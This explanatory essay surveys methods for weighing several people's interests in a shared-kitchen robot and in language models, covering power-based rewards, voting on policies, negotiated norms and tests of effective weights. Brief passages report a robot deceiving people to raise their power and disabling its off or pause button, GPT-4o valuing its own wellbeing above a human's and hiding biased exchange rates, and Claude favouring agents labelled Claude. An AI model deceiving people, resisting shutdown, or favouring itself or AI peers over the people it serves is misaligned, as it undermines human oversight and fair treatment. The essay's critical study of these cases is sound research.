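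The designer can remove 60 of the colours from the list of goals, but she is then judging what matters in other people's lives. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others and that someone could manipulate the list. They hope to build the list from general data on human goals, perhaps with the help of language models, so that the robot needs no data about any particular person. That would probably remove most of the colours, but it might also leave out a goal that only a few people have, such as cooking in a kitchen without a trace of peanut.

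They also suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list of goals. But a designer still has to decide how finely to describe the world, and distinguishing 64 colours of light creates 64 goals. In the 2025 paper, they had rejected single states as goals partly because the results would change whenever someone made the world model more detailed.

They also suggest giving likelier goals more weight and updating these weights as the robot learns about people. By adjusting how fast the robot learns, a designer could choose anything between an agent that only protects abilities and one that helps with what it thinks a person wants. This handles the lamp well, but it needs the estimates of preferences that the method was meant to avoid. A slow learning rate might be a reasonable compromise, since the robot would stop counting lamp colours nobody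 uses without relying entirely on its guess that someone wants tea.

### Power that people shouldn't have

Heitzig and Potham argue that a measure that rewards choice need not favour giving people dangerous options, because the robot also counts the power people would lose later. Their example is a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds a choice, but taking it removes almost all the others. For someone with about 100 other goals, a patient robot would supply the pill only if the chance of her taking it at any step were below about one in a million. They expect the robot to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because the total gives more weight to those with less power.

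This reply works best for large harms. Suppose Alice has 16 possible goals this evening and can reach all but one, which is to read the letters in Bob's locked drawer. Bob has eight goals and can reach all of them with certainty, and one is that his letters stay unread. If the robot unlocks the drawer, Alice's fraction improves by 0.0042, falling from 1/15 to 1/16. The robot treats all of Alice's goals as equally likely, so Bob's chance of keeping his letters private falls only to 15/16, and his fraction worsens by 0.0019. The robot unlocks the drawer because Alice's gain is larger than Bob's loss. Most people would say that Alice's access to Bob's letters shouldn't count in her favour at all, but the designer can't exclude it without a view about who is entitled to what.

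The robot may also deceive people to increase their power. In a 2025 example from Heitzig and Potham, two people can each insist or give way. If both give way, each reaches her goal with a probability of 3/4. If only one insists, she is certain to succeed, and the other succeeds with a probability of 1/3. If both insist, each succeeds with a probability of 1/6. Anyone who expects the other to insist does better by giving way, so the robot can get both to give way by convincing each that the other will insist. With a $\zeta$ of 2 and a $\xi$ of 1, the sum of fractions is then 3.6, compared with 10 when only one insists and both have accurate beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot expects them to do.

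They are less sure that the robot's resistance to being switched off needs fixing. In their calculations, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it expects a pause to reduce their power enough, it may disable the pause button too. The authors point out that the robot disables a button only when doing so increases total human power, so this may not be undesirable. But the robot relies on its own estimate of that total, and people are most likely to need the button when the estimate is wrong.

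## Voting on policies and following agreed norms

Even the rewards based on power end with a sum over people, so the designer still has to decide how much gain for one person makes up for another's loss. People who share a kitchen usually vote or agree on house rules rather than calculate this trade-off, and researchers have adapted both methods for agents.

### Using volume in place of rank

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers an agent that chooses one policy for several people, each with their own reward function. Watching people doesn't reveal the scale of these functions, so the paper uses voting rules, which need only each person's ranking of the policies.

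But nobody can rank all the policies, because there are too many. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so a model with 243 states and six actions, the size used in the paper's experiments, has $6^{243}$ of them, or about $10^{189}$. If policies can also choose actions at random, there are infinitely many, and no policy can have a numbered place, such as third, in someone's ranking.

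The solution first describes each policy by its state-action occupancy, the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. Suppose the robot decides only where to leave the pan each evening, on the low shelf or the high one. One number $x$, the share of evenings on the low shelf, then describes a policy, and all the policies form a line from 0 to 1. With three places for the pan, they form a triangle. In larger problems they form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions. Three constraints define this shape: the shares can't be negative, they add up to 1, and in the long run the robot enters each state as often as it leaves it.

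A person's average reward under policy $\pi$ is

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, R_i(s,a),$$

where $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time spent on action $a$ in state $s$, and $R_i$ is her reward function. Policies that she finds equally good therefore lie on a flat slice through the polytope, with everything she likes less on one side. The volume of that side, as a fraction of the whole, takes the place of a rank. It is the probability that she likes the policy at least as much as one drawn at random from the polytope. If Alice wants the low shelf, a policy with $x = 0.7$ beats 70% of policies for her. For Carol, who wants the high shelf, it beats 30%.

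If we multiply Carol's rewards by ten and add 7, she still ranks the policies in the same order, so the slice and her 30% don't change. Summing people's rewards would instead give her ten times the influence.

### Four rules for the pan

Familiar voting rules work on policies when volumes replace ranks. The last column of the table shows each rule applied to Alice and Bob, who want the low shelf, and Carol, who wants the high one.

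| Rule | What it selects | Guarantee | Computation | Evenings on low shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The policy that beats a share $\alpha$ of all policies for the most people | Everyone can approve if $\alpha$ is at most about 0.37 | NP-hard for $\alpha$ above 7/8 | All, if $\alpha = 0.8$ |
| Borda | The policy with the highest total of everyone's volumes | No minimum for any one person | Difficulty unknown | All |
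| Proportional veto core | A policy that no coalition can block | Any share of the people can veto the same share of policies | Polynomial, given volumes | Two thirds |
| Quantile fairness | The policy whose lowest volume for anyone is highest | At least about 0.37 for everyone | Polynomial, given volumes | Half |

The approval rule's outcome depends heavily on its threshold. At 0.8, Alice and Bob approve of policies with $x$ of at least 0.8, Carol approves of those with $x$ up to 0.2, and the majority wins. At 0.5, all three approve of alternating between the shelves, so that policy wins. If several policies tie, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia choose the one with the highest sum of returns. They first rescale everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1, so the original scales have no effect here either. At a threshold of 1, people approve only of policies that are best for them. Unless P = NP,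 no efficient algorithm can then guarantee much more than a $1/\sqrt{n}$ share of the maximum number of approvals, where $n$ is the number of people. A solver for mixed integer programs can still find the winner in cases of moderate size, because the program needs only one yes-or-no variable per person.

For the veto core, people take turns striking out the policies they like least, each removing an equal share of the original volume. Alice strikes out everything with $x$ below 1/3, Bob strikes out the next third, and Carol strikes out everything above 2/3. This leaves only the policy that uses the low shelf on two thirds of evenings. In practice, each person strikes out slightly less than their share so that some policies always remain.

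The guarantee for quantile fairness comes from the geometric theorem that any flat cut through a polytope's centre of mass leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume, about 37%, on each side. The policy at the centre of mass therefore beats at least that share of policies for each person, whatever their preferences. Because that policy doesn't take preferences into account, the algorithm searches for a better one. It picks a share $q$, calculates the return each person would need for a policy to beat a share $q$ of policies for them, and checks whether a single policy can give everyone at least the return they need. If so, it tries a higher $q$, and otherwise a lower one. The resulting policy also reaches at least a share $q$ of the highest possible Borda score.

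No method can promise more than $1/e$ in every case. Suppose three students each hate a different one of three places for the pan. Whatever the robot does, one of them finds the pan in the place she hates at least a third of the time, and that beats at most 4/9 of policies for her. With more students and more places, the figure falls towards $1/e$. (The paper's proof gives each person one action they like instead of one they hate. With three people, equal shares would then beat 5/9 of policies for everyone. The bound is right, but that example doesn't reach it.)

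These rules evaluate whole policies, so they can give credit for a coin toss, whereas rewards for final states can't. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, where each action adds a piece of text to a statement. It chooses probabilities for the possible statements by maximising the product of everyone's expected utilities. For the pan, this product is $x^2(1-x)$, which is highest at $x = 2/3$, the same answer as the veto core. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change the best policy, but adding a constant to them can.

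### Tests with five warehouses

In the *Policy Aggregation* experiments, an agent can inspect at most one of five warehouses at a time. A neglected warehouse becomes risky and then has an incident. People care about different warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor. The table shows the results with each person's return rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index is 0 if everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, and higher is better.

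| Rule | Gini, 5 people with one warehouse each | Nash | Gini, 10 people with random sets of warehouses | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Worst-off person | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval at 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval at 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

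Maximizing the sum of raw returns almost ignored one person. Quantile fairness gave the most equal results, and Borda did about as well or slightly better on Nash welfare. But the test assumes that the random factors are meaningless, so, like rescaling to equal ranges, it ignores real differences in what people have at stake. The researchers also compared their rules only with sums of raw returns, although sums of returns rescaled to equal ranges would have been the closest competitor.

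Equality on this measure isn't always desirable either. If 39 students want the low shelf and one wants the high shelf, quantile fairness still gives that student half the evenings, while the veto core gives her one in forty.

Each rule took under ten minutes to run, after up to two hours of sampling random policies to estimate the volumes. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia say that handling more than thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms. A kitchen with 20 objects, each in one of three places, already has about 3.5 billion states. The agent must also know the whole model and keep a separate reward function for each person. People may still gain by misreporting their preferences, though they would have to act out the false preferences if the agent learns from behaviour.

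### How the list of actions affects the result

Like variance normalisation, volumes are sensitive to duplicate options. Suppose the designer lists the left and right ends of the high shelf as separate places, and nobody minds which end the robot uses. The line of policies becomes a triangle. Using the low shelf on a share $x$ of evenings now beats $1-(1-x)^2$ of the policies for Alice and $(1-x)^2$ for Carol. These are equal at $x \approx 0.29$, so under quantile fairness the low shelf's share drops from 50% of evenings to 29%. Under the veto core it drops from 67% to 42%, so Carol gains a lot under either rule from how the robot's software lists the options.

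Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a similar sensitivity in reward models for chatbots, which may score an answer differently depending on how many paraphrases of it are among the candidates. Exact copies are easy to merge, but near-copies are harder. For the robot, a designer could measure volume using only differences that somebody cares about, but she would then have to decide how small a difference is too small to count.

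### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem concerns procedures that turn individual rankings into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives four conditions:

- The procedure works for any coherent preferences people might have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single person's strict preferences always decide the outcome.
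- The overall comparison of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With at least three options and at least two people, no procedure meets all four conditions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) therefore concludes that anyone who trains a reward model on several people's comparisons should say which condition their method fails to meet.

The volumetric Borda rule violates the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. A person's scores for two policies differ by the volume of policies she ranks between them, so her opinion of those other policies affects the comparison. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that this condition is unjustifiably strong and that replacing it with a suitable weaker version removes the impossibility.

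Arrow's theorem still allows a designer to choose an acceptable policy. The veto core, for example, always contains at least one. A designer who has only people's rankings must give up one of Arrow's conditions, but the theorem doesn't apply to a designer who can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, impose similar conditions on an agent's reward but allow such comparisons and require that swapping people's utility functions make no difference. The reward must then rank actions by the plain sum of everyone's utilities.

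Kulkarni and Neth also give a reason to vote on policies instead of single actions. Suppose that every evening, all the students want the robot to cook rather than clean the drain. If the robot follows their vote each time, the drain eventually blocks and nobody can cook. A policy of cleaning the drain once a week goes against everyone's wishes on those evenings, but they may all prefer it to a blocked drain.

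### Voting within groups first

A designer can also let each group vote and then combine the groups' choices, giving each group a weight. Residents might want this because they needn't show their individual answers to anyone outside their floor. Suppose five of nine students want the low shelf and four want the high one. The table shows two ways of dividing them into groups of three.

| Grouping | Votes for low and high in each group | Result |
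|---|---|---|
| No groups | 5–4 | Low |
| By floor | 3–0, 1–2, 1–2 | High, by two floors to one |
| By year of study | 2–1, 2–1, 1–2 | Low, by two years to one |

The groups are all the same size, so the same options win whether groups are weighted equally, by membership or by the square root of membership. The low shelf loses when votes are grouped by floor because the first floor's unanimous vote counts no more than a vote of two to one. It would win if the first floor had a weight of 3 and the others 1, but the designer would need a reason for that weight other than the result she wants.

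The way voters are grouped can also change the result under the veto core. The robot uses the low shelf on a third of evenings if each floor acts as a single voter, two thirds if each year does, and five ninths if everyone votes individually. The grouping stops mattering if each group passes on its members' total Borda scores instead of its winner, because adding the scores in any order gives the same total. Any weights then apply to those totals.

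Grouping doesn't help much if the rankings leave out how much the outcome matters to each person. Suppose the allergic student needs the robot to wipe peanut dust off the counter every evening, while the other eleven students would rather it didn't spend time on this. Under the Borda rule, the robot never wipes the counter. Under the veto core it wipes on one evening in twelve, and under quantile fairness on every other evening. None of these is safe for her, and most households would settle the question with a house rule.

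### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. A self-driving car should keep to the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. The system would still use people's preferences to learn what these standards require and what a particular user wants, but satisfying those preferences would not be its overall aim.

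Part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case is that preferences change over time, depend on context and adapt to oppressive surroundings. Survey answers can also mean different things. A student might say what would be best for her, what would be best for everyone, or whether a counter meets the standard for "clean". They point out that people who rate chatbot responses usually give judgements of the last kind, about whether a response is helpful or harmless. Adding these up as if they measured welfare confuses whether a response meets a standard with how much it benefits people. The judgements can also be wrong. For instance, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, they will rate it as harmless.

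They also doubt that anyone could compute or agree on a total for all of humanity, or that a company under commercial pressure would build a system that served everyone impartially. Negotiated standards depend less on goodwill, because self-interested parties can accept rules that benefit all of them.

Residents who share a kitchen robot would agree on its duties to the next person: shut the fridge, leave surfaces free of allergens, and don't use other people's food without permission. The person who ordered dinner would still decide what the robot cooks. Duties, limits and sometimes vetoes replace the caring weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest letting copyright holders veto a chatbot's reproduction of protected stories, even if most users would enjoy it. An allergic student could have a similar veto over leaving peanut dust on surfaces. The small gains to students who find wiping a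 nuisance could not add up to override that veto, however many of them there were.

Following agreed norms handles the allergy better than the voting rules do, and the robot doesn't need to know whether an allergic student is coming. Norms are less useful for smaller questions. They may allow the pan on either shelf, and the robot then still needs a vote, a sum or a habit to choose between them.

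People may also fail to agree on a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the system can follow norms that people would hypothetically accept. They add that disagreement does little harm if each party can run its own system without affecting the others, but people who share one counter can't do this.

### When the robot works out what people would agree to

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to handle cases that the rules weren't written for. The ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach with full information and unlimited time. Nobody has either, so the system approximates this agreement with less demanding methods. It can follow a stored rule, simulate a negotiation or ask the people themselves, depending on the stakes and how unusual the case is.

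One way to define the ideal is to choose the arrangement $x$ that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have without an agreement:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x).$$

Suppose Alice is away, her milk will be sour by morning, and Bob wants porridge. The house rule forbids using her milk, which leaves both their gains at 0. If the robot uses the milk without replacing it, Bob gains 4 and Alice gains nothing, so the product of their gains is still 0. If it uses the milk and Bob buys a fresh carton, Bob gains 3 and Alice gains 1. The product is then 3, so the robot expects they would agree to this. The formula must also require that nobody loses, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

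Doubling Alice's numbers doubles every product, so it doesn't change which arrangement is best. But it can change which reasoning method the robot chooses, because the robot subtracts a fixed penalty for using each method from the expected product. If the penalty for simulating the negotiation is 4, a product of 3 doesn't justify it and the robot follows the rule. Doubling Alice's numbers raises the product to 6, so the robot simulates the negotiation.

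Levine and colleagues keep weights as one of the approximations. Instead of the designer choosing the weights, people can bargain once over how much each person's welfare should count, and the system can store the result and maximise a weighted sum. Levine and colleagues consider equal weights a reasonable default.

The researchers tested several language models on 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, such as opening a protected file when its owner was out of reach. In half the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone affected. Models prompted to follow rules did well only when the rule gave the right answer. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but produced the most text. Models that first chose between following the rule and simulating a negotiation fell in between on both accuracy and length. The researchers wrote the cases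 and marked the contractualist answer as correct, so the test shows that models can apply contractualist reasoning when asked. It doesn't show whether real people would have agreed, and an owner may well object to an agent that uses their property because it imagined their consent.

### Giving roles their own voice

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) proposes a system that represents several roles and makes them respond to one another's arguments. Each role has duties, kinds of evidence it may use, limits to its authority and conditions for passing a decision to a human. This distinguishes a role from a persona, which only imitates a type of person.

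Their example is a clinic's scheduling assistant. A patient's pain is getting worse, the next specialist appointment is six weeks away, and the patient can't afford more time off work. One role represents medical safety, another the patient's money and time, and a third the fair use of appointments. Safety takes priority over a simple vote if there is evidence of possible harm. The clinic's policies limit the acceptable options, and the choice among them then depends on the patient's circumstances.

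In the kitchen, a safety role would require a clean counter, and a role for the cook would choose the least tiresome way to clean it. A role for the residence would check that the robot wasn't running the extractor fan during quiet hours. In the dangerous case, an order of priority replaces the weights, and a record of the arguments lets the students see why the robot acted as it did. For other cases, Ratto and colleagues suggest weighting positions by how common they are and by expertise, equity or institutional role. They don't say how large these weights should be, and they leave building and testing such a system to future work.

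### Whether norms preserve past power

House rules often favour whoever was there when people made them. If long-standing residents have always had the low shelves, a robot that learns the kitchen's customs will keep putting newcomers' pans out of reach. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) adds that a system's norms can restrict people who never accepted them, as when a chatbot refuses to use gendered language in someone's email. On this account, the restriction may be coercion, depending on the circumstances, and the main coercer is whoever set the norms.

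Even a new negotiation can preserve old advantages. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten hours of kitchen time to divide. Without an agreement, Bob gets four hours because he is always home first, Alice gets none, and they waste the other six arguing. Suppose they choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over this outcome. If Alice receives $a$ hours, that product is $a(6-a)$, which is highest at $a = 3$. Bob gets the other seven hours, mainly because he would lose less if the talks failed. If neither would get any hours without an agreement, they would get five each.

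Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many existing norms are oppressive, so they argue that the agent should follow standards that people would accept from a fair starting position and that no one affected could reasonably reject. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise calls for fair deliberation over the standards for each model's role. Levine and colleagues' method lets a system revise an old rule if the people affected would no longer agree to it. Ratto and colleagues draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied how some positions in a field have more authority than others to define what counts as valid. They want the system to show whose views it used, correct for inequalities where appropriate, and exclude oppressive views from the deliberation and explain why.

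Adding up preferences doesn't avoid the objection either. A newcomer who has never had a low shelf may have stopped wanting one, and a sum would then count her resignation as satisfaction. Simulating a fair negotiation could at least include what she would claim if she had the same standing as the others. But somebody has to decide which starting position is fair, and a simulated newcomer can only make the claims that the robot's model of her includes. Twelve students can hold a real meeting, which is a better source of rules than a simulated one. Next year's students can't attend, so the rules should probably expire when they move in.

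## Measuring the weights an agent actually applies

Even if a designer gives a student a caring weight of 1, the trained robot may behave as if the weight were 0.5. Training may have stopped before it found the best policy, the robot may misjudge what she wants, or the model's states may leave out some of the harm the robot does to her. An agent built on a language model usually has no caring weights in its code, but its choices can favour some people over others. In both cases, a tester can try to infer the effective weights from what the agent does.

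### Finding the switching point

Since caring weights act as exchange rates, the tester can recover their ratio by offering a series of trades in which the other person's gain $g$ stays the same and the agent's loss rises each time. If the agent changes its mind at a loss of $c^*$, the two sides balance there:

$$\alpha_i\, g = \alpha_1\, c^*, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1} = \frac{c^*}{g}.$$

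Trades between two other people reveal the ratio of their weights in the same way.

Suppose a clean counter is worth 20 points more to the allergic student than a dusty one, and the robot loses a point per step. The tester moves the sponge a little further away every evening. The robot still wipes the counter when this takes nine extra steps, but not when it takes eleven. It switches at a loss of about ten points, so, ignoring discounting, the student's weight is about 10/20, or half the robot's own. If the robot's choices vary between evenings, the tester can repeat each trade, fit a curve to how often the robot accepts, and use the loss at which it accepts half the time as the switching point.

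This calculation assumes the robot also expects a gain of 20. Suppose instead that its reward gives her a weight of 1, but it thinks there is only a 50% chance she is allergic and that cleaning makes no difference to her if she isn't. It then expects a gain of 10 and also switches at ten steps. A second trade can distinguish between the two explanations if the robot is right about what that trade is worth to her. In the table, the second trade is shutting the fridge, which is worth 6 points.

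| | Weight | Expected gain from a clean counter | Switch for the counter | Switch for the fridge | Switch for the counter once the robot learns of the allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight | 0.5 | 20 | 10 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
| Wrong belief | 1 | 10 | 10 steps | 6 steps | 20 steps |

A low weight on a person's values lowers every switching point by the same factor, while a wrong belief affects only the trades it concerns. But if the robot underestimates by half how much she values everything, the tester can't use trades to distinguish this from a weight of 0.5, because only the product of weight and value enters the reward. The tester then has to check the robot's estimates directly.

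If those estimates come from a language model, one check is to ask for them in several ways and compare the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) does this for flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms, and tests whether a single utility function in dollars could produce the average answers to every kind of question. If no such function could, but the person's preferences fit one, at least one kind of question gives wrong estimates. Even if the answers are consistent with each other, they could all be wrong about the person.

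### Inferring altruism by watching

A tester who can only watch has a harder job, because she also has to work out what each person wants for themselves. If Alice keeps passing plates to Bob, she may care about Bob or she may just like passing plates. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* gives a way to separate the two. Its model gives agent $i$, in a group of $n$, the reward

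$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r_k,$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's intrinsic reward, meaning what it wants for itself, and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism level. Because of the division by $n-1$, an altruism level of 1 in a group of five gives each of the other four a caring weight of ¼.

Observing the same people in different groups can separate each person's altruism from their intrinsic reward. Suppose Alice passes plates when she works with Bob, who likes delivering meals, but stops when she works with Carol, who likes only cooking. She was probably doing it for Bob. If there is one more person than a group holds and everyone is observed in two groups, people's policies provably determine each altruism level exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. This also requires each person's partners to behave differently enough that the same action leads to different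 results in the two groups.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Everyone knows what the others want.
- Each person is equally altruistic towards everybody.
- A person's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and on their own action.
- People choose better actions more often according to a fixed formula, and all of them are equally consistent.

The first assumption rules out the wrong beliefs that caused the problem with the counter. The second rules out individual caring weights, so the method couldn't show that a robot favours Alice over Bob. The last provides the common unit. If Bob in fact chose twice as consistently as Alice, his rewards would look twice as large as they are, and Alice's concern for him would look half as large as it is. The researchers' best practical method doesn't require people to follow the formula exactly, but it still measures their behaviour by how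 closely it matches the formula.

The tests used only simulated agents. One set used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and altruism levels between −5 and 5. Another used a small kitchen modelled on the video game Overcooked, where three chefs worked in pairs and were all indifferent or slightly hostile to each other. In the table, random guessing would give an error of 1. Every method received the same amount of data.

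| | Best method, several groups | Best method, one group | Earlier method, one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, random games | 0.024 | 0.352 | 0.855 |
| Altruism, kitchen | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| Intrinsic rewards, kitchen | 0.016 | 0.225 | 0.330 |

These errors are squared, which makes them look small. If random guessing means drawing evenly from −5 to 5, the best method typically missed the altruism level in the random games by about 0.6 with several groups and by 2.4 with one group. The same conversion gives an error of about 0.26 in the kitchen, where the true levels all lay between −0.25 and 0. The kitchen test therefore gives little evidence about whether the method can tell mild hostility from indifference.

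The researchers also tested what happens when a designer uses the inferred rewards. They replaced one chef with an AI partner whose reward included the other chef's estimated reward, multiplied by a chosen altruism level. With estimates from several groups, the other chef did better as the level rose, almost exactly as if the AI had known the true rewards. With estimates from the earlier method, raising the level didn't help the other chef and sometimes made things worse. So an agent can give someone's estimated reward a large positive weight and still harm her if the estimate doesn't match her actual values.

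### Exchange rates in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for weights that nobody had written down. They gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or another, and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, then fitted a mean and a spread for every outcome with the same formula as the version of distributional preference learning that uses normal distributions.

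Across 23 models, the larger ones gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. To get exchange rates, the researchers then fitted a curve for each kind of good $X$,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the quantity, such as the number of lives saved. Two quantities are an even trade if their utilities are equal. When two goods have the same slope $a$, this happens at a fixed ratio,

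$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}.$$

Measured this way, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. In a separate test that measured wellbeing in years of healthy life, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

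The ratios are less reliable than the rankings, partly because they depend exponentially on the gap between the two values of $b$. If $a$ is 1, a ratio of 10 corresponds to a gap of 2.3, and halving the gap reduces the ratio to 3.2. A modest change in how often the model picks "A" can therefore change the ratio a lot. If the slopes differ, the ratio also varies with the number of lives, whereas a caring weight in the reward formula is the same at every quantity. With slopes of 1 for American lives and 0.8 for Japanese lives, one Japanese life could be worth ten American lives while a hundred were worth only about 400.

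### Whether the ratios survive a change of question

The first objection is to the forced choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two answer scales. On a four-point scale, which had no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking resulted largely from how the question was asked.

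A forced choice can still reveal indifference if the tester presents the options in both orders, because a model that always picks the first option when it doesn't care will then choose each outcome half the time. A habit of breaking ties in favour of one country also wouldn't explain a ratio of 10, since the habit should stop affecting the choice as soon as one option saves more people. "No preference" may just be an answer the model learned in training to give when someone asks whose life matters more. Neither format shows what the model would do if it had to hand out a limited supply of medicine.

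The wording of the question also affects the measured weights. The question describes two observations about the world and doesn't say that choosing one group means losing the other. A model might compare them as pieces of news, and news that someone was saved from an illness is also news that they were ill. In an informal rerun of the published code, stating who would die under each option reduced GPT-4o's ratio from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7, but the order of Nigeria, Japan and the United States stayed the same.

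Khan and colleagues found similar instability in models' answers to ordinary opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

Later studies using the original type of question have mostly found coherent rankings too. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models, so the objections about wording also apply to it. It found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that valued people roughly equally across race and sex. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of religions, animal species, countries and policies for seven models. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices that weren't used to fit them.

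Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told the model that if its entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect a difference when there was one. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached, so the models didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

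This is good evidence that a ranking is not a goal the model pursues whenever it can, but weaker evidence about how the model allocates resources. A model might write equally good essays for every cause and still favour one group when asked to divide a budget, because dividing a budget is much closer to the choices that produced the ranking. Testing for this requires tasks in which the agent decides who gets what.

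### Regard for other AI agents

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) used tasks of this kind in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, but with other AI agents as the recipients. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for its own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm someone who may have welfare. Whether AI agents have welfare is an open question, and the researchers measured only whether models act as if other agents' welfare mattered. They did the work through Anthropic, which makes one of the five models they tested.

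In one of the seven settings, an agent's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and a second agent can't make progress unless the first gives up some of its places. In another, the agent manages a subagent that receives hostile comments on its code. In a third, the agent must design an experiment that might distress the model it studies. Across all seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard 38% of the time on average, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 did so 27–32% of the time.

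The models helped in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Claude offered comfort more readily than resources, and GPT did the opposite. Grok almost never comforted anyone but gave up its place in the queue most often. The percentages also don't measure how much an agent would sacrifice for a given benefit to someone else. An agent that helps in 38% of cases may give others little weight but usually be able to help with little sacrifice, or it may give them a lot of weight but usually have to sacrifice a lot to help.

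In one of the tests, Claude monitored conversations between agents and could step in when one was abusing another. The instructions warned that stepping in would leave some number of other conversations unreviewed, and the test varied that number. Claude always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as it rose towards 200. This gives a switching curve like the one for the sponge, but only for the three of six conversations in which the number made any difference. To infer a weight from the curve, we would also need to know what share of the unreviewed conversations Claude expected to be abusive. If it expected one in twenty, switching at 20 would mean that it gave equal weight to the agent in front of it and an unseen one.

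Another test changed only the recipient's name. In a task about sharing resources, Claude shared with a GPT model labelled as Claude 51% of the time, but with a Claude model labelled as GPT only 15% of the time. The label had a significant effect and the actual model did not. Claude rated the two models' abilities about equally, at around 75 out of 100, which is evidence against the explanation that it expected Claude models to make better use of the resources. It might still have trusted one more than the other. Its explanations didn't show why it favoured the Claude label, since it usually described sharing as efficient and refusing as a need to focus on its own task.

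Cassel and colleagues can't tell whether concern for the recipient causes any of this behaviour. A general aversion to anything resembling distress or a habit of being helpful could have the same effect. The results also don't show how these models weigh one person against another, but the same label test would work with people. A tester could give a scheduling agent identical requests for a room, change only the name or job title on each, and compare how often each person gets the room.

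### Five tests for an agent that serves several people

A designer can combine these methods into a short series of tests to run before an agent starts work.

| Test | What should happen | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Vary one person's weight | Behaviour changes at the weights that arithmetic predicts | Incomplete training, wrong values, or harm missing from the state |
| Split a group in two | Nothing changes | Weights that depend on how the designer drew the groups |
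| Rescale one person's values | Nothing changes if her weight shrinks to match | Hidden normalisation, or units that set her influence |
| Add a bystander whom nobody mentioned | She does about as well as with no agent present | A reward or prompt that omits people the agent affects |
| Report the worst-off person beside the total | Both are acceptable | A good total that hides a serious loss |

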